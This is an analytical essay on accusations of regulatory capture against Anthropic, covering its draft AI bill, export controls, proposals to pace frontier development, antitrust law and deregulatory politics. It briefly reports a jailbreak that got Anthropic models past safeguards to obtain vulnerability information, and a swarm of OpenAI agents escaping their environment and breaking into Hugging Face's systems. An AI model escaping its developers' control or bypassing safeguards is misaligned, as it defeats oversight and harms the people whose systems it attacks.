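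Sacks answered that Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue American driving licences. He predicted long queues for approval and an advantage for China, which would not accept the same constraints. Queues are a real danger if companies have to wait for tests before releasing anything. They would also delay Anthropic's own models. Anthropic takes in more than $5 billion a month, and although much of that comes from older models, few companies would lose more from a slow agency.

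Amodei's reply therefore holds for most small companies, which would have no duties, and for companies content to stay some way behind. It is weakest for the few companies that might overtake Anthropic and for open-weight developers near the frontier.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Days after Amodei published his essay, the government forced two of Anthropic's frontier models off the market. The company offered Mythos 5 only to organizations it had vetted, and had just released Fable 5, a similar model with extra safeguards, to everyone else. On 12 June the Trump administration placed export controls on both. Masnick (2026) explained on the technology blog Techdirt that the order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the models. Anthropic could not tell which of its customers were foreign, so it shut both models down for everyone.

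The cause of the restriction was a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets a model past its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had used one to obtain information about a few software vulnerabilities, and Amazon alerted the government. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The restriction was temporary, but it led the British government to study how losing access to American models would affect the country.

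Masnick thought Anthropic had been asking the government to build it "a regulatory moat", and told Amodei to be careful what he asked for. But the government did not use the kind of power Amodei had requested. He wanted independent tests, a short list of risks and protection against arbitrary decisions, while the administration relied on national security powers with no such process. If Anthropic described the jailbreak accurately, its own framework would not have allowed the shutdown, because a few minor vulnerabilities do not pose a significant risk of catastrophe.

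This episode counts against the idea that Anthropic expected to control its regulator. The company was already in a dispute with the Pentagon when it published its proposal, and it took a risk by asking a hostile government to take more power over its products.

But how a government uses its power is weak evidence of what a company hoped to gain. Anthropic may have misjudged the administration, or expected the law to outlast it. It may also have wanted a statute partly for protection, since a company that fears arbitrary orders is better off if the law allows orders only against proven dangers and lets a court overturn them. After the shutdown, Anthropic wrote that governments should block models only through a fair and transparent evaluation. Such protection would also help small developers, so wanting it is self-interested but not an attempt to keep out competitors.

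The accusers were also inconsistent. Masnick observed that some venture capitalists who had accused President Biden of planning to shut down powerful models now defended President Trump for doing it, while others stayed silent. By August the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria", according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). Even without a law on blocking models, then, developers were no longer free to release them as they chose.

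### The draft bill

On 16 October, Politico published Anthropic's draft bill, which the company had been showing to congressional offices in confidence. Stanciuc (2026) described its main terms in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to make the case in a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

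The draft was weaker than the June framework in several ways. Hashim (2026) identified some of them through a close reading of the text in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*.

| Subject | June framework | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Government standards, and possibly licences | Evaluators register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| Payment of evaluators | Government money or a pooled fund | The developer may pay, if the sum does not depend on the result |
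| Grounds for blocking | Missing reports, a poor evaluation or a significant risk of catastrophe | A foreseeable, imminent risk above the harm threshold |
| Power to block | An agency, either directly or through a court | A federal court, at Commerce's request |
| Changes to the rules | Yearly review by an agency, with some power to make rules | Commerce cannot set standards for evaluators or for safe models |
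| State laws | Congress should override them only with a law at least as strong as the framework | Federal law overrides those on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports |

The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. It would also have to consider how much blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups that sponsored SB 53, objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. That harm would still be part of the case, because Commerce would have to prove the risk first. After that, the only other harms the court would have to consider are those that blocking the model would cause.

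The bill would have overridden the frontier provisions of SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, whose yearly audits had not yet begun. It would also have prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, but it left child safety and civil rights laws alone. The draft does not meet the condition Anthropic set in June, when it said Congress should not override state law unless the federal regime "meets or exceeds the strongest measures" in Anthropic's framework.

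### Would it have swept in start-ups?

Sacks criticized the draft the day after it appeared, in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He conceded that some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but warned that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

He is right that 10²⁵ FLOP is no longer the frontier. By August 2024, three models had used more than three times as much. The draft's threshold was therefore about two years behind the leading models. It was also one-tenth of SB 53's, so if a training run at SB 53's threshold costs $100 million, one at the draft's costs about $10 million. As prices fall, many more start-ups will be able to afford one.

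Anthropic had a reason to want a lower computing threshold. When it endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it called 10²⁶ FLOP an acceptable starting point but worried that this might miss some powerful models. A lower threshold covers more of these, but also many harmless ones, so it needs a second test to exempt the small companies that make them. In the June framework, the financial conditions were that test. They would limit the rules to a small number of developers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. That group plainly includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but not a start-up with $50 million in revenue and $200 million in research spending, however much computing power it uses.

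Sacks's objection depends on whether the bill combines the compute threshold with the financial conditions. The compute threshold alone would cover more start-ups every year, but adding the financial conditions would exempt start-ups until they had enough money to comply. "Most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration in either case, because most software companies buy access to a model or adapt an existing one rather than training their own at this scale.

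### The opposite objection

Safety campaigners thought the bill required too little of anyone it covered. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI predicted that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest, least demanding audits. If he is right, a start-up covered by the bill could comply cheaply, and much of the damage Sacks feared would not occur.

The technology writer Brian Merchant (2026) called the draft a bad joke and argued in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* that it was the real regulatory capture. In his view, Anthropic would set its own terms, change almost nothing about its business and use up the political will for a stronger law. He noted that none of the summer's incidents would have met the harm threshold, including the one in which OpenAI's software helped to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open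 models. His claim that AI models could cause dozens of deaths without penalty goes too far, because the threshold determines when the government may block a model, not whether victims can sue.

Gold (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that Anthropic "found itself on the defensive". Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, replied to the critics on X that the draft turned the June framework into legal language for a few congressional offices and did not include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill is showing lawmakers what it would accept. He found the terms unacceptable even as a compromise.

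Cimino then responded to the main criticisms. On preemption, he said that Congress should override state law only narrowly and in exchange for a strong national standard. He pointed out that the draft preserved state laws on child protection and whistleblowers, and the right to sue under state common law. But he admitted that the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models. He added that some members of Congress would be reluctant to pass any AI law without preemption. Mowshowitz preferred the promised revision to a defence of the original text, but denied that the draft set a strong standard.

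Cimino said Anthropic wanted courts to act quickly on blocking models in an emergency, as they can on urgent dangers in workplaces or from chemicals. He thought a power that great needed protection against abuse, but that the bar should not be so high that nobody ever used it. Mowshowitz replied that a workplace accident is an ordinary danger, while a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He noted that even in workplace cases, the government can get a temporary order before the employer has a chance to respond. He wanted the government to stop a dangerous model first and argue in court afterwards. The evaluator might also be the government's only source of information from inside the company, and the company would have chosen it.

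Cimino also said the draft would not replace the government's export controls or its other national security powers. That claim is hard to reconcile with the provision that no other agency or official could suspend a model. If he is right, the bill would not have protected Anthropic from another order like the one in June.

Cimino said that Anthropic had taken the harm threshold's figures from California law, that they did not free companies from liability, and that it was probably time to reconsider them. Mowshowitz thought the figures had always been a political compromise, and that the summer's incidents had strengthened the case for lower ones. SB 53 uses the figures to define the risks that a company must study and describe, which is a small burden if the risk turns out to be remote. The draft bill uses them to set the level of danger that Commerce must prove before anyone can stop a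 model. A threshold that is reasonable for the first purpose may be much too high for the second, especially when the danger must also be imminent.

Hashim reports that Cimino expected later policy proposals to address some of the draft's other weaknesses. Hashim himself saw the bill as Anthropic's attempt to protect itself after "a capricious executive branch" had targeted it. Mowshowitz likewise thought Anthropic worried more about enforcement against itself than about whether the government could enforce rules on everyone.

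This fear was reasonable after the June shutdown, and it explains why Anthropic wanted a court to decide. It may also explain why the draft gave Commerce no power to set standards, since a hostile official could have set standards that were impossible to meet. It does not explain why state courts should be unable to suspend a model, since they do not answer to the White House. It also does not fully explain self-certified evaluators, because in June Anthropic had warned that companies might shop for lenient evaluators and suggested ratings and random assignment to prevent it.

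These provisions would have helped every large developer, including Anthropic's rivals, so they look more like an attempt at corrosive capture than at an entry barrier, though the evidence for even that is mixed. Hashim says the draft has better provisions on security, failures of containment and automated AI research than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July that he otherwise preferred. A company that wanted only the lightest rules would have had no reason to add them. The FRONTIER Act would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI, so Anthropic was not alone in wanting a national rule to replace them.

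### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, which had organized the 2023 extinction statement, released a new statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the company's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitments to pause development unilaterally. By 24 November they had counted more than 1,000 signatures, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark.

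This complaint is almost the reverse of Sacks's. He thinks Anthropic exaggerates the danger to obtain rules that hurt its competitors, and he wants fewer rules. The November statement accuses Anthropic of adding to the danger it describes, and whether that is true does not depend on which laws the company supports. If the accusation is right, the remedy is more restraint, starting with Anthropic. But some signatories were accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, so the signatories cannot all have had the same remedy in mind.

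The two complaints overlap on Anthropic's dropped promise to pause alone. The promise was better evidence of sincere fear than any essay, because keeping it would have cost the company sales. By dropping it, Anthropic gave up some of that evidence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published the same month, Amodei (2026) wrote that he builds AI because the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build it. If so, it may be safer for a careful company to stay in the lead than to stop, but a company that wanted the profits of leading would find the same argument convenient.

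The November statement is also a problem for critics who treat Anthropic, its early investors and the safety groups as a single network. The Center for AI Safety had received money from Open Philanthropy, whose main donor was an early investor in Anthropic. Yet the center published its attack while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, when it could have hurt the company most.

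## The 2026 calls to slow development and the antitrust question

Anthropic's testing proposal would have let the government stop individual dangerous models. Over the same months, the company argued that the whole industry might need to slow down, and in September Amodei suggested that competing laboratories agree to limit how fast they develop AI. Some critics, after earlier accusations that Anthropic wanted rules that would hurt its rivals, now accused it of wanting to form a cartel with the largest of them. In a cartel, competitors agree to sell less or charge more.

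### From an option to pause to a plan

On 4 June, Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's research arm, published an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. They wrote that AI could not yet do this but was already speeding up AI research, and that people might lose control of systems that could. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, they thought the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development".

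Quartz (2026) described the essay as a call for a mechanism that would let developers and governments slow down together. The Institute promised to research how this could work and to hold talks with policymakers and other companies, but the essay did not propose a law or an antitrust exemption. Anthropic, which four months earlier had dropped its promise to pause alone, said it expected to pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

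The first objections were about feasibility and motive. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, called the plan "an extremely complex process of AI arms control". The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) cited the group's own research to dispute the idea that self-improving software would become all-powerful. In *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, the blogger Manton (2026) called it "pretty convenient" for Anthropic if competitors stopped developing while it kept earning billions of dollars in revenue.

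On 28 July, employees of the leading laboratories published a one-sentence statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international project to create the technical means and institutions "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. A copy of the list saved that day (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, and Willison (2026) later gave the total as 1,324. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed.

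The statement was less independent of the companies than a list of employees suggests. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording and that pacing was "in everyone's interest", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

That summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development. In early September, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

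Amodei published his essay on Saturday 12 September, a date given by Hendrix (2026), in *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?*. In it, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's might be able to take over the entire internet. He did not want to halt training. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had done so. He proposed three steps:

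1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once and asked governments to require it of other frontier companies.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei wrote that some of this coordination was "legally challenging" and would need government support.
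3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that the other side complies.

Amodei wrote that "for antitrust reasons" it would help if the US government mediated the companies' discussions "or at least" enabled them. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also thought certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. This is a smaller request than a general exemption for AI companies, though its effect would depend on which conversations it covered.

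### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms, a test called the rule of reason. But they treat a few kinds as illegal per se, which means they refuse to hear any justification. Agreements to limit output are usually illegal per se, because companies that jointly sell less can charge more.

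Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a joint pause has the form of an output limit, since competitors would be agreeing not to develop and release products. He quotes the Supreme Court's statement of the rule on output limits from a case about televised college football. The court made an exception to the rule in that case because a sports league cannot exist without some agreement among its teams, but it still struck down the limits.

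An exception might not make a pause legal either. When a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety, the Supreme Court called that argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product, but no company can count on that.

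The risk also depends on how much the companies promise one another. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then stop work on similar models. Someone investigates and fixes the problem, and everyone resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. The scheme could take three forms:

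- Each company decides for itself whether to stop, perhaps under public pressure. This carries little legal risk because there is no agreement.
- Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test would still halt another company's work.
- The companies sign a formal agreement to pause together. A court might find this illegal per se.

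A pause is more likely to hold if the companies commit to it in writing, notify one another, check compliance and punish cheating. But each of these steps would also help a plaintiff prove an agreement existed.

Companies have more freedom to cooperate on research. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that a federal law on joint research guarantees that qualifying projects are judged under the rule of reason, and lets companies limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times the loss. The law could cover sharing test methods and research findings, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only those already released. Felstead suspects they feared that going further would attract regulators' attention. The two agencies that enforce federal antitrust law withdrew their general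 guidance on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and by June 2026 they had opened a public inquiry into replacing it.

Antitrust law also allows companies to campaign together for a law. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that railroads had not violated the Sherman Act by campaigning jointly for laws that would hurt truckers. AI companies therefore would not break antitrust law by lobbying together for rules that burden start-ups, even if the campaign were a clear attempt at regulatory capture.

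Only the second of Amodei's three steps clearly raises an antitrust problem. A company can take the first step, admitting evaluators, on its own, and the third is for governments. Companies could adopt common safety standards with moderate antitrust risk, but an agreed limit on progress is the kind of promise Felstead thinks their lawyers would have good reason to advise against.

### The cartel charge

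David Sacks had stepped down as White House AI czar in March but still chaired the president's council of science advisers. Within a day of the essay, he replied that Anthropic and OpenAI were the frontier and could slow down whenever they liked. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks told the companies to stop pretending the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also rejected an approval process that would replace product liability, and thought lawsuits and market pressure already gave the companies reason to be careful.

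Sacks's argument is powerful because it offers an easy way to test whether executives' warnings are sincere. A chief executive who believes that the next model could cause a disaster can delay it now, without a waiver, a statute or a new agency. If the executive will act only after the government changes the law, it is fair to ask whether the change would also benefit the company.

The conservative commentator Erick Erickson developed the charge in The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026). He read Amodei's sentence about antitrust as an admission that the head of a dominant company knew the talks would otherwise be illegal and wanted Washington to take part for protection. He also noted that Amodei had asked Congress to require transparency and audits but had not mentioned product liability. Erickson thought Anthropic had chosen the remedy that would cost it least, because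 the cost of an audit is fixed while liability grows with the harm a product does. He added that the most exposed competitor was Meta, whose open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. He expected that gap to close unless Washington kept it open.

Amodei's sentence is weaker evidence than Erickson claims. A cautious lawyer would also advise a company with an honest safety plan to ask for a government mediator, and members of an illegal cartel usually hide their talks from the authorities. But openness does not prove innocence, since the airlines in Stigler's article did not need to hide anything when a federal board kept out new competitors for them. The point about audits applies only to the companies that have to pay for them, and Anthropic's June framework would have exempted small companies.

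People who wanted more regulation raised similar objections. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, a Washington Monthly article, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". They offered a way to structure safety talks until "real leadership arrives in Washington". If companies can lawfully discuss safety this way, an exemption would mainly benefit those that want to discuss something else. This argument is strong for talks about test methods and incidents, where the legal risk is moderate, but weaker for a binding limit on progress, which might be illegal however carefully the companies conducted their talks.

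In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) called President Trump a fool for saying no regulation was needed, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026) shows that conservatives were still asking in December who would benefit most from Amodei's rules.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who has long analysed technology executives' manifestos, accepted that Amodei believed what he wrote but described the plan as "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic". The company was ahead in the race, already did much of the testing it wanted the government to require of others, and was not worried enough to delay its share offering.

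Karpf's best example is the embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replied that banks accept those supervisors because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic was advertising entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who earned a fifth of that while working beside Anthropic's staff would eventually apply to join them, and one who earned as much would probably be paid with money from the company's own investors. Karpf thought the result would resemble Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, whose fraud the auditor failed to stop.

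Amodei partly answered this by asking governments to require the evaluators at other frontier companies. A legal requirement would supply the force that Karpf found missing, but it would not determine who hires the evaluators or what they earn. Weak evaluators would help every large developer, so on this point Karpf's criticism is closer to a charge of corrosive capture.

### Why not slow down alone?

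Clark and Favaro had answered Sacks's argument before he made it. They wrote that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" but would not give society the time or the institutions it needed. If less careful developers took the lead, everyone might be less safe. Felstead notes that no laboratory paused after the 2023 open letter, and he thinks this was because none could be confident the others would follow.

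The same difficulty arises with Sacks's remark to the two chief executives that they could most easily avoid superintelligence if they would "agree not to build it". Such an agreement may be what the Sherman Act prohibits. There is no antitrust problem if each of them decides separately, but then each has to trust the other.

Altman weakened the case for a waiver when he said, two days after the essay, that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. This supports Sacks and the Washington Monthly writers, because at least some cooperation was going ahead without a waiver. But it does not show that the cooperation was lawful or included a limit on progress.

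On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in federal court in California. They alleged an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products, but did not claim that the safety fears were fake. They asked for triple damages and a court order ending the agreement. Stan reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and contains no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs wrote that the companies had "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" their agreement. They used Amodei's remarks about a waiver as evidence that the companies knew of the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence of intent.

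The lawsuit was filed six days after the essay, which makes it hard to dismiss the legal worry as a pretext. But anyone can file a complaint, and this one still has to show that the companies agreed on something. Several executives can publicly endorse the same idea without agreeing with one another to act on it.

In November Amodei moved towards legislation, proposing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* a law that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Felstead had called legislation the cleanest solution to the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. But unlike a voluntary agreement, a statute can also bind companies that never wanted to slow down, which raises the question of regulatory capture again.

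### Who gains from a joint slowdown

An invented example shows why companies might want an agreement and when it would protect the leader. Alpha's best model is 6 steps ahead of Beta's, where a step is the progress a company makes in one month at full speed. Over the next year, each company can race and advance 12 steps, or slow to half speed and advance 6.

Before accident losses, each company would earn $10 billion if the two were level at the end of the year. Each step of lead moves half a billion dollars from the company behind to the company in front. Each company also expects accidents to cost it $4 billion if both race, $3 billion if only one does, and $1 billion if both slow down. If both race, for example, Alpha stays six steps ahead and earns 10 + 3 − 4 = $9 billion, while Beta earns 10 − 3 − 4 = $3 billion.

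| Profits in billions of dollars | Beta races | Beta slows |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha races | Alpha 9, Beta 3 | Alpha 13, Beta 1 |
| Alpha slows | Alpha 7, Beta 7 | Alpha 12, Beta 6 |

Alpha and Beta each earn more by racing, whatever the other does. So both race, although each would earn $3 billion more if both slowed down. This is a prisoner's dilemma, to which Axios compared the laboratories' situation in July, and it is the main reply to Sacks. If Alpha follows his advice and slows down alone, it loses its whole lead and $2 billion, and still bears most of the danger.

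But the same reasoning would apply to an ordinary cartel. Suppose there is no danger and slowing down only saves each company $2 billion in computing costs. If both race, Alpha earns $13 billion and Beta $7 billion. If both slow down, they earn $15 billion and $9 billion. Each could still do better by cheating, so they would again want a binding agreement with inspections. The companies' wish for such an agreement therefore cannot show whether they fear a disaster or want to spend less on competing.

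The form of the limit is more revealing. An agreement could set a speed limit, with both companies going at half speed, or a ceiling, a fixed level that neither may pass until it can show that going further is safe. Suppose the ceiling is six steps above Alpha's present model. Under either rule, the most capable model at the end of the year is equally powerful and, for simplicity, the expected loss from accidents is $1 billion.

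| Agreement | Alpha's lead after a year | Alpha's profit | Beta's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, and both race | 6 steps | $9 billion | $3 billion |
| Speed limit for both | 6 steps | $12 billion | $6 billion |
| Ceiling for both | None | $9 billion | $9 billion |

The speed limit protects Alpha because Beta, also moving at half speed, would need 12 months instead of 6 to reach Alpha's present level. A total freeze would also protect Alpha, which could go on selling the better model, as Manton complained in June. Under the ceiling, Alpha has to stop while Beta catches up at full speed. A leader that cared only about profit would gain $3 billion from the speed limit and nothing from the ceiling. The ceiling is less safe in one respect, though, because Alpha would reach the most dangerous permitted level after 6 months instead of 12.

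A company outside the agreement would catch up under either rule. If Meta's models are four months behind, as Erickson wrote, and Meta continued at full speed while the leaders went at half speed, it would catch up in eight months. The leaders would then have to give up their lead, abandon the slowdown or ask the government to bind Meta as well. Critics of regulatory capture should watch for that request, although a government would have to grant it if Meta's models were just as dangerous.

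### The terms that decide it

Whether a real agreement would work more like a cartel or a safety measure depends mainly on these terms:

- **The limit.** Amodei's "limits on the rate" of progress in September and "speed limits" in November sound more like the rule that protects Alpha. But if they applied only to companies at the frontier, those behind could still catch up.
- **Who is bound.** An agreement among the leaders alone slows the leaders. One that also binds companies several months behind protects the leaders unless the followers get more room to advance.
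- **How it starts and ends.** Clark and Favaro wrote that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. If the leading companies decide, they can keep it going for as long as it suits them.
- **What the companies may discuss.** They need to share test results and evidence that they have slowed down. They do not need to share prices, customers or plans for unrelated products.

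Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A critic may find this the most telling phrase in the essay, because an agreement that preserves every company's advantage also preserves the leader's. But anyone proposing a slowdown to companies that could refuse it would have to present it this way. A leading company would give much stronger evidence of putting safety first if it agreed to a ceiling and let rivals catch up while it waited.

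Felstead's suggested change to the law on joint research would settle some of these terms in advance. Congress would allow competitors to restrict output only in response to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered capability, for a limited time and through a public process open to review. He opposes a general exemption, partly because the AI industry is already concentrated. His conditions would make it hard for companies to use a waiver to fix prices or to prolong a slowdown after the danger had passed. Without them, a waiver would remove a protection the public has against large companies, and could amount to corrosive capture even if the danger were real.

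## How the charge was used in deregulatory policy

Senators first heard the charge of regulatory capture at Altman's hearing in 2023. By the summer of 2024, some of them cited it as a reason to reject AI regulation, and in February 2025 Vice President JD Vance made the charge before world leaders in Paris. The Trump administration repealed federal AI rules and tried to stop the states from making their own, but in 2026 it accepted some oversight.

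Officials may use an argument because it persuaded them or because it supports a decision they had already made. Dates help distinguish the two, as does the officials' reaction when the large companies changed sides. Anyone who opposed AI rules because the biggest companies wanted them should have had second thoughts once most of those companies opposed the rules too.

### From "Little Tech" to the Senate

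Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of a16z, turned the charge into a political programme on 5 July 2024 with *The Little Tech Agenda*, "Little Tech" being their name for technology start-ups. It argued that successful companies use their political influence to put up "a wall of laws and regulations that protect and entrench their positions" (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024). Andreessen and Horowitz promised to support politicians who helped start-ups and to oppose those who did not, whatever their party.

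AI takes up little of the essay. Andreessen and Horowitz expected regulators to respond to it with investigations and threats, as they had to blockchain, but did not discuss whether it might be dangerous. Their other complaints included a proposed tax on unrealized capital gains and regulators who stopped large companies from buying start-ups. The complaint about takeovers is hard to reconcile with the argument about capture, because a start-up that sells itself to a large company stops competing with it. It makes more sense as the view of an investor who profits from such sales.

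In another essay, a16z repeated Andreessen's claim that some campaigners for AI rules are bootleggers, who "know they're protecting market share". A campaign group has no market share of its own, so the claim needs evidence that a company is backing the group.

Six days after the Little Tech essay, the argument came up at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing that was mostly about privacy. The official record, *The Need to Protect Americans' Privacy and the AI Accelerant* (2024), lists 18 senators as present, including Ted Cruz of Texas, Eric Schmitt of Missouri and Vance, who then represented Ohio.

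Vance accepted that chatbots could help predators reach children, but he worried that such concerns were being used to justify "overregulation attempts that would frankly entrench the tech incumbents", according to the transcript published by Tech Policy Press. He said the heads of large companies often came to Congress to describe AI's "terrible safety dangers" and demand quick regulation. He feared that if Congress acted under pressure from them, it would benefit the companies rather than consumers.

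Vance's stated reason here is regulatory capture, though he named no company or bill. Morgan Reed, who heads a trade group for app developers, agreed with him. Reed later told Senator John Thune that licences go to the companies with the most time and lawyers, and that a licensed market ends up with "three, four, maybe five competitors".

Schmitt went further, saying that only the largest companies could comply with sweeping rules, "which is precisely why I believe big tech supports these proposals". He accused those companies of an "unholy alliance" with the Biden administration. But not all big technology companies supported the proposals being made at the time. Meta had written against California's SB 1047 the month before. Schmitt also had reasons for opposing such rules that did not depend on capture. He wanted to protect private investment, thought existing laws already covered crimes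 such as fraud, and suspected the administration of using AI rules to silence its opponents.

Fear of helping incumbents did not have to lead to deregulation. Thune wanted a law that would require companies to assess the riskiest systems but not to get the government's approval. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, recommended stricter duties for companies such as Google and Meta than for small businesses. Vance asked which states had protected privacy well, so that Congress could learn from the states' successes and mistakes before setting a national rule. A year later he was vice president in an administration that wanted to stop states from regulating AI.

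The argument may still have motivated Vance. Axios (2024) noted a few days after the hearing that he often took independent positions on technology and had co-sponsored a bill on children's online safety. A senator who distrusts large technology companies could, without contradiction, want to regulate them on one subject and doubt their requests for regulation on another.

His source for the argument is less clear. Broadband Breakfast later called the Little Tech essay the defining moment of the 2024 election, but senators had discussed regulatory capture at Altman's hearing more than a year before a16z published the essay.

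### The repeal of Biden's executive order

President Biden's order of October 2023 directed federal agencies to write AI guidance and required developers to report on their most powerful models. Trump revoked it in January 2025, on his first day back in office, and replaced it within the week.

The order's critics had mostly objected on other grounds. While Biden was still president, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told a House subcommittee that the order exceeded the president's legal authority. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress had passed in the 1950s to encourage production, and Thierer complained that Biden was using the act to restrict some kinds of innovation. Twenty state attorneys general had raised a similar objection. This legal argument did not depend on whether large AI companies supported the order.

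The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* describes the repeal as a rejection of "fundamentally fear-based" policy that treated AI mainly as a source of danger. This is closer to the charge, since critics accused companies of spreading that fear. But someone can think a policy is too fearful without believing that anyone profits from it.

The capture charge would also have been a weak argument against the order's reporting rule, which applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and so would have fallen on the richest developers first. In December 2023, Trump promised to cancel the order and spoke of the danger of censorship. This was seven months before the Little Tech essay and Vance's remarks, so neither of those persuaded him to make the promise.

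### Vance in Paris

Three weeks after the repeal, Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris that restricting AI would "unfairly benefit incumbents". He later said that those demanding the most aggressive regulation were very often companies that already had an advantage, according to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He added that "when a massive incumbent comes to us asking us for safety regulations", officials should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company.

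That question is worth asking about any rule, but Vance did not try to answer it for a particular one. It assumed that large AI companies were asking for safety regulation, which was no longer true of most of the largest ones by February 2025. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, the year before.

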